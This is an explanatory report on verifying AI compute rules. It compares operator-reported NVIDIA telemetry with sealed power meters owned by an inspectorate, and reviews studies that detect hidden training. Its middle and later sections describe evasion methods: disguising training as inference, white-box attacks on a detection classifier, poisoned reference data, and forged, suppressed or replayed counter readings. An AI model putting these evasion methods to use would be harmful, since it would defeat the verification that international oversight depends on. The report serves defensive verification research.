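# Operator-Reported Accelerator Telemetry and Independently Installed Sealed Meters in AI Compute Verification

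## What an inspectorate needs to know, and who controls the instruments

Verification of AI computation means checking, from outside, what the chips in a data center have been doing. Any rule that limits computation needs it, because the operator, which runs the data center and has to obey the rule, also has the best view of the chips. The outside body that checks compliance, the inspectorate, has two sources of physical evidence. The first is telemetry, which it can request from the operator. Accelerators, the chips built for AI work (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs), carry sensors and counters for power, temperature, clock speed and utilization. The operator's software collects these readings, on NVIDIA chips usually through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). The second source is the inspectorate's own meter, which it can attach to a power cable and seal in an enclosure that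 shows whether anyone has opened it.

Telemetry is much more detailed than readings from a meter on a cable, but the operator's chips and software play no part in producing the meter's readings.

### Training, inference and operation counts

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The chips run examples through the model, calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error, exchange the results and repeat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a training run to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first large run. Inference is the use of a finished model. The parameters stay fixed while the chips process the prompt (prefill) and then generate the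 answer piece by piece (decode).

Training and inference draw power differently. In a large synchronized training run, all the chips compute together and then slow down together to exchange results, so the whole cluster's load rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model inference as having no such cycle, because serving software reshuffles its batch of requests at every step. They also warn that a meter detects the periodic schedule rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can be mistaken for training.

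Rules usually state the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of that year's most powerful systems at about 10^25 FLOP. The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. An NVIDIA H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format, so a thousand of them running at half that rate would reach 10^24 in a little over three weeks.

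An operation count means little without a rule for which operations to include and how to weight them. The A100, an older NVIDIA chip, peaks at 312 trillion operations a second in 16-bit formats and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers, which are not floating-point numbers. The draft treaty uses the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher. A chip may also execute more operations than the algorithm requires, because software sometimes repeats a calculation to save memory. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) counts executed operations because those are the ones that use energy.

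### Four claims to check

*The accelerators are idle.* This claim is fairly easy to check when the chips have no power. Where other methods cannot give enough assurance, the draft treaty would have operators switch the hardware off, with inspectors or an approved mechanism continually confirming that it stays off. A chip that is on but idle still draws power, and the operator influences how much through its clocks, fans and idle states. An inspectorate therefore has to know how much power that machine draws when idle before it can conclude anything from a low reading.

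To verify that the accelerators performed no more than a stated amount of computation, the inspectorate needs a total for the whole period, with no gaps. Wasil and colleagues hoped in 2024 that a reasonably accurate figure for a site's energy use would give a reasonable estimate of its operations, at least for large violations. The conversion is imprecise. Kimpson and colleagues explain in their work on covert compute that the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where they are stored in memory and the supply voltage. The operator controls all of these, and a meter outside the chip does not measure any of them separately.

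The claim that *the accelerators ran inference and not training* concerns the kind of work, regardless of its volume. One chip can alternate between the two, so the rule must specify the unit to be classified. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, cut recordings into five-second windows and counted a window as training if it held at least one complete optimizer step, when the parameters change. An inspectorate could choose a more lenient unit.

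*The operator's records are complete.* The operator's declaration is its statement of what its chips are doing. Hidden computation is work that runs on monitored chips but is missing from the declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the accuracy of declared work and the absence of undeclared work as separate goals. It divides the second goal into accounting for all use of known data centers and making sure no hidden ones exist. Meters and telemetry at a declared site can help only with the accounting.

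*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how such accounting might work. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, outsiders check the entries, and the operator then shows that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. The other claims depend on this one, because a computation total drawn from an incomplete registry is too low even if the arithmetic is correct.

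### From the site feed to one accelerator

Electricity reaches a large data center through a site feed from the utility, typically at thousands of volts, and transformers step the voltage down. The current then passes through backup supplies and distribution panels to the racks that hold the servers. The backup supplies are banks of batteries that bridge an outage until generators start. Power supplies in the rack or server convert the current from alternating to direct, cables or metal bars carry it to each accelerator board, and regulators on the board lower the voltage to roughly one volt at the chip. Power for cooling and lighting branches off before the racks. Layouts vary, and some sites put batteries in the racks.

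The operator can take readings at nearly every stage, and an outside meter could sit beside most of them.

| Point in the path | Load behind it | Operator's reading | Place for an outside meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site feed and transformers | The whole site, cooling included | Utility bills, building-management records | Incoming supply, either side of the transformer |
| Backup supply | The equipment it protects | The supply's own monitoring unit | Output cables |
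| Rack | Servers, fans, network switches | Rack power strips, server management controllers | Rack input |
| Accelerator | One board | On-board sensors, through NVML | The board's supply cable |

Kimpson put a Rogowski coil, a loop that goes around a cable without cutting it, on the auxiliary supply of a single NVIDIA H200 and took nearly 200,000 samples a second. The coil does not respond to a steady current and the rig had no voltage channel, so it recorded fluctuating current, not power. In the study of facility power, Kimpson and colleagues doubt that a real agreement would often give inspectors such close access. They expect retrofitted meters to sit at the rack or the facility input and take about ten readings a second.

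The farther a meter is from the chip, the less an inspectorate can learn from it about the chip's activity, and slower measurement is only part of the reason. Everything between the accelerator and the meter can smooth the signal or suppress part of it, and the load of other equipment dilutes it. Batteries and generators are downstream of the site feed, so for a time they can supply the racks with energy that a meter at the feed is not registering.

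Monitoring power from outside the site gives even less detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification mechanisms, notes that it requires the utility's cooperation and that the size of a load does not identify a site as an AI facility. A utility can see a continuous draw of 10 megawatts, but a 2023 estimate cited in the taxonomy put the number of data centers above that size at between 335 and 1,325, which is probably an undercount.

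### Five kinds of independence

A meter described as "independent" may still depend on the operator in some respects. Its independence is determined by who owns the sensor, who has physical access to it, who calibrates it, who carries the data and who interprets the result.

Owning the instrument lets an inspectorate choose the hardware and control it before installation, but this helps little if only the operator's staff can enter the room where it is installed. Kimpson's threat model assumes that the inspectorate owns the probe and that the operator cannot physically interfere with it. The experiment did not test these assumptions, because the H200 sat in a research test bed hosted by Amodo Design, not in the building of an operator with a motive to conceal its activity. Exclusive access would also be hard to negotiate. A sensor sensitive enough to expose training might also expose trade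 secrets, which is why Baker and colleagues call for extensive vetting of such devices. If the operator's side does the vetting, it will handle the device, or an identical one, at some point.

Telemetry is weakest in how the data reaches the inspectorate. The operator controls both the chips that produce the readings and the software that carries them. Kimpson and colleagues, in their paper on covert compute, say that to rely on these readings against a hostile operator, an inspectorate would need both monitoring firmware that can prove its identity to an outsider and tamper-resistant paths for reading the counters, and that neither exists yet. An external meter avoids the operator's chips, but if its readings leave the building over the operator's network, the inspectorate still needs a way to tell whether anyone has altered or replayed them.

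Whoever sets the calibration factor that converts a sensor's signal into watts can scale every later reading. Calibration in a broader sense, the choice of reference data, matters as much. Kimpson's monitor compares live current with reference recordings of permitted work, which the inspectorate makes on the operator's own chips during a period of temporary access. With honest references, the monitor flagged every window in which training ran beside declared inference. Kimpson then contaminated the 340 reference windows that set the alarm threshold with 18 windows of training, in a scenario where the inspectorate owned the probe and nobody had tampered with it. The monitor then missed every window of one such hidden training run, and it raised no more alarms on declared work than before. A test with openly run training did not reveal the fault either, because the monitor still flagged more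 than 99 percent of that training.

To interpret a reading, someone has to decide what permitted work looks like and how large a departure from it justifies an accusation. That judgment relies partly on information from the operator. The calculation in the covert-compute paper, for example, assumes that the declared work ran, which a power meter alone cannot confirm. The usual remedy is re-execution, in which the inspectorate reruns a sample of the declared work on hardware it trusts.

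Independence from the operator also does not guarantee independence from the operator's government. Under the draft treaty, a Coalition Technical Body would choose the verification methods, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

The operator and the inspectorate can also share control. An inspectorate might own a sensor whose data the operator transmits, or rely on the operator's meter after calibrating it, as nuclear inspectorates sometimes do with equipment they share with a plant.

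### Where the proposals come from

The idea of checking compliance with training rules by monitoring chips took much of its present form in a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. Later papers cite it for having chips log their activity for later analysis and for re-running part of the declared work. Both methods rely mostly on the chip and the declaration.

In their November 2024 survey, Scher and Thiergart covered a wider range of mechanisms and assumed that the cheating party would be a well-resourced state. They thought it "likely difficult" to classify such a state's chip workloads from non-invasive measures like power consumption, though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and so to correctly labeled examples. Re-running declared work faced a different obstacle, because it requires a computing facility that both sides trust. The vast majority of the approaches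 they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used.

Baker and colleagues (2025) divided verification into six layers, each meant to give largely separate assurance. One layer uses on-chip security features built into the accelerator. Two use off-chip devices, with taps on the network between chips in one and analog sensors such as power meters in the other. The remaining three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. On-chip features offer the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but inspectors may not be able to trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing. Off-chip devices could be added to existing hardware. Power meters have one role in the larger plan, which is to help estimate the total computation that the declared and re-run work should add up to. Baker and colleagues expected both the on-chip and off-chip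 layers to remain open to circumvention until research made substantial progress.

Article VII of the draft treaty, published in November 2025, puts these options into legal language. Parties would accept continuous on-site verification of total chip use at every declared cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. The methods "may include" in-person inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms, operators' declarations, re-running declared work, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. This wording does not require a power meter or specify who should own it. The drafters write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

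### The position in December 2026

Governments have since acted on AI, but mostly on related questions far removed from metering data centers. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

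In the United States, a 2023 executive order briefly required developers to declare models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The current approach is voluntary. In September 2026, six companies, including NVIDIA, signed a White House commitment that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as centered on independent audits and internal controls. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards. An auditor could conceivably ask for telemetry, but the audits' stated subject is model safety.

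The chip bills before Congress are about where chips are located. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act as requiring a way to track location, by facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes committee text that would accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one such mechanism. An inventory can establish that a chip is still in its rack, but not what it computed there. The measures were not yet law on December 3, when the Senate Banking Committee chair endorsed a slate of chip bills that lawmakers want in the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). NVIDIA had announced tighter safeguards on its own exports three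 days earlier, CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

As reported, none of these measures requires an operator to give accelerator telemetry to an inspectorate or to let the inspectorate install its own meter. Energy-reporting and grid rules in the European Union, China and elsewhere are a separate body of law, and some may well require metering at a site feed for billing or grid stability. The experiments are still small. Kimpson's probe monitored one accelerator running a model of 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the facility-level study used simulated power traces.

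## What chip and server telemetry measures

Telemetry is easy to misread even when the operator reports it unaltered, because some counters do not measure what their names suggest and others cover only part of the time.

### From the sensor to the log

A power reading begins at a shunt, a resistor of a few thousandths of an ohm in the board's supply line. The voltage across it is proportional to the current. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) took several NVIDIA cards apart to examine this circuit for *Part-Time Power Measurements*. One consumer card had shunts of 5 milliohms, so a current of 10 amperes would produce 50 millivolts. A monitoring chip on the back of the board measures this voltage to find the current, which is multiplied by the supply voltage to give the power. Some older or cheaper cards lack the circuit and estimate power from the activity of different parts of the GPU.

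The board then averages its measurements over a short window and refreshes the result at fixed intervals. NVIDIA publishes little about this step. According to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the driver, which is the software the operating system uses to control the chip, keeps a buffer of recent power, utilization and clock samples. NVML returns the values to any program that requests them, including nvidia-smi, the command-line tool that comes with the driver. A logging program then writes them to disk at its own interval, recording duplicates if it queries faster than the board refreshes the value and skipping values if it queries more slowly.

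Querying a GPU's power sensor can also change the power draw being measured. *Accuracy Analysis of Power Sensors in Compute Servers*, a poster from RWTH Aachen University, reports that a server drew less power when software began to query the GPU's sensor, because the queries caused the chip to lower its clock speed.

### The nine counters

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how much an observer could infer from nine NVML counters. They chose counters that every NVIDIA GPU has offered since the Pascal generation of 2016. The definitions below follow NVIDIA's documentation, in which a kernel is a program that the GPU runs as one unit.

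| Counter | What it measures | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Percentage of the sample period with at least one kernel running | The period lasts from a sixth of a second to a second, depending on the product |
| Memory utilization | Percentage of the sample period with reads or writes to the GPU's main memory | It is not the share of memory that is full |
| Memory used | Amount of GPU memory that programs have reserved | Reserved memory may be inactive |
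| Power draw | Watts for the whole board | It may be a one-second average or a much shorter one |
| Temperature | Degrees Celsius at the GPU core | It lags behind power and depends on cooling |
| SM clock | Frequency of the streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the chip's main computing units | The operator can fix it |
| Memory clock | Frequency of the GPU's memory | The operator can fix it |
| PCIe transmit | Megabytes a second that the GPU sends over PCIe, its standard link to the server | It covers the last 20 milliseconds |
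| PCIe receive | Megabytes a second that the GPU receives over the same link | It covers the last 20 milliseconds |

A program that reads the PCIe counters once a second measures traffic for 2 percent of the running time. Some newer designs connect the GPU to the server's main processor by another link, so their PCIe figures may miss most of the traffic.

The availability and scale of the counters also depend on how the operator configures its machines. An operator can divide one NVIDIA GPU into several isolated instances, and NVML does not currently report GPU or memory utilization in this mode. According to NVIDIA's *Change Log*, driver version 570 removed the fix for a bug that made PCIe throughput read 1,000 times too high. An inspectorate would need each machine's driver version and configuration to interpret the logs.

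### What "GPU utilization" counts

The GPU utilization counter measures the percentage of time that at least one kernel is running, although its name suggests the share of the chip's arithmetic capacity in use. A kernel that occupies one of the more than 100 streaming multiprocessors on an H100 raises the reading as much as one that occupies them all. If some kernel is always running, the reading is 100 percent, even if that kernel spends most of its time waiting for data.

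Multiplying utilization by the chip's peak speed therefore gives only an upper limit on the computation. At its peak 16-bit rate, an H100 could execute about 8.5 × 10^19 operations in a day, but it could also show 100 percent utilization all day while executing a tiny fraction of that number. NVIDIA warns that a memory check can cause high readings while the driver starts up, even though no customer's program is running.

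Since the Hopper generation, NVML has also offered counters called GPM that come closer to measuring work. They include the share of streaming multiprocessors (SMs) in use, the activity of the tensor units (the circuits for multiplying matrices, which do most AI arithmetic) and the mix of number formats. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, collected both kinds of reading for four weeks on 52 servers in normal use, each with four H100s. Power had a correlation of 0.79 with the utilization figure in nvidia-smi and 0.95 with SM utilization, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

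These newer counters also need correction. They count activity in clock cycles, and an idle chip's clock slows down, so idle time adds too few cycles to the total. In tests on several applications, the raw values for SM utilization and a related measure differed from a detailed profiler's by an average of 28 and 9 percentage points, respectively. Adjusting for clock speed and idle time cut the differences to about 2 and 1 points. Rahman and Tajdari did not use GPM counters, though they expected measuring tensor activity to help.

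### Average power, instantaneous power and energy

NVML reports three measures of electricity use. *Average power* is the mean for the whole board over the last second. It is available on the Ampere generation and later, except on the chip used in the A100. *Instantaneous power* is the board's latest measurement, which is also an average, but over a shorter time. The *energy counter* is a running total in millijoules since the driver was last loaded, and subtracting one reading from a later one gives the energy used between them.

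The energy counter would be most useful to an inspectorate checking a limit on total computation, because two readings can cover a whole month. The counter resets whenever the driver reloads, so the log has to account for every reload. Since version 595, NVML can also report the total time a GPU has had its driver loaded. Comparing this with the logged hours could reveal hours missing from the log.

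*Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's data-center chips have the energy counter but most workstation and consumer cards do not. *Energy-Aware Performance Characterization of Kokkos Kernels Across Precision Levels* (2026) timed 100 updates of the counter on two H100s and found a typical interval of 100 milliseconds. That is still much finer than average power. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the energy counter because a one-second average cannot separate short bursts of inference from the gaps between them.

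### Readings that cover a quarter of the time

Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs, including ten A100s and ten H100s. They recorded the readings from nvidia-smi while running a load that switched regularly between high and low power. For the cards in their own laboratory, they also took 5,000 readings a second from a meter in the supply cables.

On an A100, the reported power changed about every 100 milliseconds. To find out how much of that interval each reading covered, the researchers ran a load that cycled between high and low power every 100 milliseconds. Readings that averaged the whole interval would stay flat, halfway between high and low, as they did on a consumer RTX 3090. On the A100 the readings swung up and down, and an averaging window of 25 milliseconds best reproduced the swings. Power drawn in the other 75 milliseconds does not affect the reading. In one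 demonstration on an A100, the reported draw for the same kernel ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

The paper's abstract gives the 25 percent figure for both the A100 and the H100, but its detailed results are narrower. The A100 had the short window under every driver. On the H100, the short window applied to instantaneous power, while the default reading was a one-second average. The paper suggests in passing that this average is built from the instantaneous values, in which case it has the same gaps.

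Readings were also inaccurate under a steady load. NVIDIA's documentation said they were accurate to within 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found errors of up to about 5 percent on most cards, or 35 watts on a chip drawing 700 watts. They attribute the errors to manufacturing differences between shunts. Since the percentage error is nearly constant for any one card, an inspectorate could measure it once and correct for it.

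Timing errors are harder to correct. When the researchers ran nine standard programs once each and used the uncorrected readings, the energy figures were wrong by 39 percent on average. They reduced the error to 5 percent by repeating each program many times and, where the sensor had gaps, inserting short delays so that the sensor measured different parts of the run. A researcher who controls the program can do this, but an inspectorate reading a log of completed work cannot shift the work's timing.

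Later papers disagree about whether the energy counter has the same gaps. *Minibatch persistency* calls the counter exact for its purpose because hardware does the adding. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) assumes that the counter inherits the 25 percent sampling. *MelT* (2026) found that the counter agreed within 1 percent with a calculation from sampled power, but if both depend on the same sensor, their agreement cannot reveal an error in it. In one unexplained case, posted on NVIDIA's developer forum as *Value from nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption seems to be off by a factor*, a user reported that a GPU's power reading was 32 watts at idle while its energy counter rose at a rate of only 14 to 20 watts. Yang and colleagues tested the power readings but not the counter, so the question remains open, though comparing the counter with an external meter under a bursty load could settle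 it.

### A bursty load, misread

Suppose an A100 repeatedly draws 400 watts for 25 milliseconds and then 100 watts for 75 milliseconds. Its true average is (25 × 400 + 75 × 100) ÷ 100 = 175 watts, but the logged value depends on which part of the pattern the sensor's window covers.

| Reading | Power in the log | Energy calculated for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 25-millisecond window, always on the burst | Steady 400 W | 400 watt-hours |
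| 25-millisecond window, always between bursts | Steady 100 W | 100 watt-hours |
| Continuous one-second average | Steady 175 W | 175 watt-hours |

The one-second average gives the correct energy but doesn't show the bursts. Energy calculated from the short window may be little more than half the true figure or more than twice it.

Real loads rarely stay synchronized with the sensor. Yang and colleagues measured a typical refresh interval of 101 milliseconds on the A100, so in this example the window would move 1 millisecond along the pattern with each reading and cover the whole pattern in about ten seconds. The log would then show a slow swing between 100 and 400 watts that never happened, although the logged power would average close to 175 watts over an hour. Yang and colleagues also say that users cannot synchronize a program with the sensor.

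The sampling gap therefore probably matters less for totals over weeks than the 25 percent figure suggests. It is a more serious problem for identifying the type of work from the pattern of readings in the log.

### What later drivers and chips changed

The same field can measure different things under different driver versions. On most Ampere and Ada Lovelace cards, the default power reading was a one-second average until early 2023, when driver version 530 shortened the window to 100 milliseconds. Later versions restored the one-second average and offered the 100-millisecond average as a separate option.

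Yang and colleagues also tested the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU and a CPU in one package. Its GPU readings covered only 20 of every 100 milliseconds, and the instantaneous GPU power reading included the CPU and probably the memory. NVIDIA's documentation now lists separate readings for the GPU, its memory and the whole module, which should make it easier to recognize when a reading combines several components.

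Driver version 570 introduced controls for power smoothing, which reduces the swings that large clusters cause in their electricity supply. The feature limits how quickly a chip's power rises and falls, and can keep it above a floor. In NVIDIA's example, a 50 percent floor on a module with a 1,000-watt maximum keeps the draw at 500 watts or more. An accurate reading of 500 watts could then come from a module doing very little computation, so an inspectorate would need the smoothing settings along with the power log.

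Yang and colleagues' tests predate the Blackwell generation, so their timing figures may not apply to it. Other manufacturers' chips also behave differently. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reports that the average power reading on AMD's MI300A takes a few seconds to reflect a jump from idle to full load. When the load alternated between one second of work and one second of rest, the reading never reached the idle or full-load level.

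### Server and rack readings

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the hardware even when the main processors are off. It can measure parts of the server that GPU counters don't cover. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) describes a server with two Blackwell GPUs whose controller reported the power drawn by the processors, memory, fans and whole system. The researchers read the controller once a second and the GPUs' energy counters ten times a second.

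The update rate of such readings varies widely. On the Dell server in the Aachen poster, the controller's readings agreed with those of a precision power analyzer but arrived at most once a minute. *Harvesting energy consumption on European HPC systems* (2025) describes Cray supercomputers whose readings for each server update every 100 milliseconds. Rack power strips give only a total for everything plugged into them.

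Measuring a whole machine's power use can reveal work that GPU counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer with a consumer RTX 5080 into a smart plug and compared the plug's power readings with the GPU's own. During ordinary work, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each additional watt the GPU reported, although individual readings typically differed from this trend by 38 watts. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under several methods of disguising training, because those methods kept the CPU busy.

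### Telling training from other work

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Tajdari, of the University of Virginia, tested whether the nine counters would reveal training disguised as other work. They ran about 150 workloads on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and recorded the counters once a second. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other activities such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and idling. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to hide the training. The runs totaled about 117 GPU-hours, an average of five GPU-minutes each.

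The study assumes that the readings are genuine. Ensuring this would require protected hardware if the operator is the suspect. The classifier divides each log into 30-second windows and computes 166 quantities for each one, including the average and spread of every counter, how closely power readings resemble those a few seconds earlier, and how quickly memory use grows. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, then estimates the probability that the window contains training.

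The classifier needs to track changes over time, because a single snapshot of the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic cannot reliably distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 ways of running inference and similar non-training work on an H100, and in 101 of them this ratio was within the range for training. But readings taken once a second can show the true rhythm only of cycles that last at least two seconds. The synchronized steps of a large training run take about one second each, so the classifier would have to rely on slower patterns and indirect signs.

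### Four accuracy figures

The paper's results come from tests of different difficulty.

| Test | Data used to fit the classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New runs from the whole collection | Other runs from the same collection, including disguised training | 98.2% accuracy |
| Unseen methods of disguise, with no access to the classifier (18 families) | Ordinary work and other families of disguise | 95.2% mean detection |
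| All unseen methods, including white-box attacks (20 families) | Same | 92.2% mean detection |
| Unseen white-box attacks only (2 families) | Same | 43% and 87% detection |

The 98.2 percent figure pools results from all nine GPU models. Rahman and Tajdari split the runs into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after fitting it to the other four. They present the result as a baseline without deception, but the calculation used 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must have included at least 413 of the 421 disguised ones. The figure measures performance on new runs when the classifier already has examples of similar work and similar disguises.

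In the same test, the classifier flagged 3.06 percent of the windows that contained no training. At that rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs doing only permitted work would produce about 300 false alarms every 30 seconds. An inspectorate could require many flagged windows before acting, or it could raise the alarm threshold, though it would then miss more training.

To test the classifier on unseen methods, the researchers grouped the disguises into 20 families. They withheld one family at a time, fitted the classifier to the remaining data and measured how much of the withheld training it detected. The 95.2 percent is the mean over the 18 families that need no knowledge of the classifier. Detection was 100 percent for nine of these families but only 59 percent for one that kept utilization low. Every run in the withheld families was training, so the mean does not measure false alarms.

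In a white-box attack, the evader can inspect the classifier and design the disguise around it. Including the two white-box families lowers the mean to 92.2 percent. Of these two, the classifier detected 87 percent of the training in the one that updated the full model and 43 percent in the one that used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters. After the researchers added examples of each attack to the classifier's data, it detected all of them.

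These figures are easy to confuse. The paper at one point reports 98.2 percent accuracy "with leave-one-out adversarial robustness", which could suggest that the figure comes from the test on unseen methods.

Including examples of disguised training in the classifier's data greatly improved detection. A classifier fitted only to ordinary work detected 6 percent of training in one family of disguises that varied utilization and none in another that adjusted it continuously. An inspectorate would therefore have to keep inventing disguises and adding them to its data. Detection was at least 99.6 percent for the multi-GPU families treated as unseen, but some of these were versions of single-GPU methods already in the classifier's data. The same two researchers also designed the disguises and the defense.

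Rahman and Tajdari argue that the inspectorate has a physical advantage in the long run. Training on a given piece of text takes about three times the computation of processing it once, because the chip must also calculate how to change the parameters. An evader cannot avoid this extra computation without training less. But the counters do not measure how much text the chip processed, so a high energy reading could come from a little training or a lot of inference. The extra computation therefore does more to limit how much training an evader can hide than to identify whether the chip was training in a particular window.

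### Workloads and scales not tested

Every experiment ran on a single machine with at most eight GPUs. The largest model trained had 70 billion parameters, and the largest used for inference had 671 billion. Training across many servers needs a network between them, which changes the pattern of communication. Rahman and Tajdari expect that pattern to remain distinctive but did not test this. They credit part of their success on multi-GPU machines to traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. None of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier could have detected it only through its effects on other readings.

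The study also omitted chips from AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon, and evaders who write their own low-level GPU code. It did not compare other sampling rates. Its training categories exclude reinforcement learning, which the draft treaty counts as training. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating answers and updating the model, so it may resemble the study's diluted training, which hid occasional updates among many batches of inference. The classifier detected 87 percent of diluted training when it had no examples of it to learn from.

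The largest gap in the ordinary workloads is inference for many users at once, which is how commercial services run. Data processing and predictive analytics are also missing. The 3.06 percent false-alarm rate was therefore measured without the legitimate workloads that an inspectorate would encounter most often.

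## When telemetry can be trusted

An operator can mislead an inspectorate by falsifying its report of what its chips did, for instance by deleting an hour of power readings. It can also disguise the work itself and report it accurately. For example, if it runs training in short bursts between batches of ordinary inference, the log may pass for inference even if every counter is correct.

Rahman and Tajdari tested only disguise, so their detection rates hold only if genuine readings reach the classifier. An operator that can falsify the log does not need to disguise its training, because it can submit the log of an idle chip, and no improvement to the classifier would prevent this. Protecting the readings does not prevent disguise or correct the sensor's gaps and errors.

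### Ways to falsify a reading

The operator can interfere with a reading at every point between the sensor and the inspectorate, including the firmware, the driver, the monitoring program and the log or network connection. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host (a server whose controlling software has full access to the GPU) can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters.

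| Falsification | Where it occurs | Evidence it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed readings | Driver, monitoring program, log or network | Gaps in the log, unexplained driver reloads, energy totals that do not match the logged power |
| Altered readings | Sensor circuit, firmware, driver or log | Counters that disagree with one another or with an outside meter |
| Invented readings | Driver, log or the connection to the inspectorate | Noise or timing unlike the real sensor's, disagreement with an outside meter |
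| Replayed readings | Log or network | Exact repeats, a wrong time or challenge number, disagreement with an outside meter |
| Replaced monitoring software | The computer that runs the monitor | A failed software check, or conclusions that do not follow from the raw readings |

Much of this evidence is weak if it comes from the same machine. Power, temperature and clock speed are physically related, so a careless change to one may stand out. But all nine NVML counters pass through the same driver, and an operator that controls the driver can change them together. Replayed readings are even harder to recognize from their content, because they are genuine. A log of last week's permitted work on the same chip has the right noise, sensor error and relationship between power and temperature.

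A second source helps only if the operator would have to falsify it separately. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) recommends several independent sources for this reason and describes power as difficult to falsify without physical modifications. That is true of a sensor the inspectorate reads directly, but not of the number NVML returns, because software can change it. The paper also warns that readings from a server's management module may be easier to spoof, because the module is off the main data path to the accelerator.

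Telemetry from honest operators can also contain anomalies. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that an earlier test could leave a GPU in a faulty state in which it reported 100 percent utilization and drew more power while doing less work. One early measurement showed a 16 percent slowdown when the true figure was 2 percent, and they had to restart the machine between tests to get clean results. A gap or a strange reading is therefore a reason to question the operator, and perhaps to inspect the site, but an accusation needs much stronger evidence.

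### Cloud tenants and operators

How far telemetry can be trusted depends on who is under suspicion. A cloud tenant rents GPU time and controls its own programs, but not the operating system underneath them, the hypervisor (software that divides a server into virtual machines) or the hardware. The cloud provider reads the counters, so the tenant can't forge them and has to disguise its workload instead. The tenant can also split a training run among several providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold. Detecting this depends on every provider being able to classify the work on its own machines.

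An inspectorate that trusts the provider can use ordinary telemetry today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates workload classification as currently deployable in cooperative cloud environments. It gives the same rating to providers' billing and usage records, with the caveat that each provider's records cover only its own customers.

An operator under suspicion controls the whole machine, so every entry in the table is available to it. The operator may also be the developer, in which case no separate provider controls access to the counters. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers an even harder case, in which the adversary is a state with physical access to the chips and influence over their manufacturers. Existing rules offer little experience with either situation. According to Ansari, the European Union, the United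 States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and none has set up an independent technical check.

### What a trustworthy reading requires

Rahman and Tajdari say their result depends on three hardware-backed guarantees when the operator is the suspect. Following one power reading from the chip to the inspectorate shows why.

The monitoring program must first obtain the value through a path that the operator's software cannot alter. It could run in an isolated region at the boundary of the GPU's firmware, or read the counters through firmware that has passed secure boot, a start-up process in which each piece of code checks the next one's signature before handing over control. Without a protected path, the operator can return any number, and later safeguards will preserve it even if it is false.

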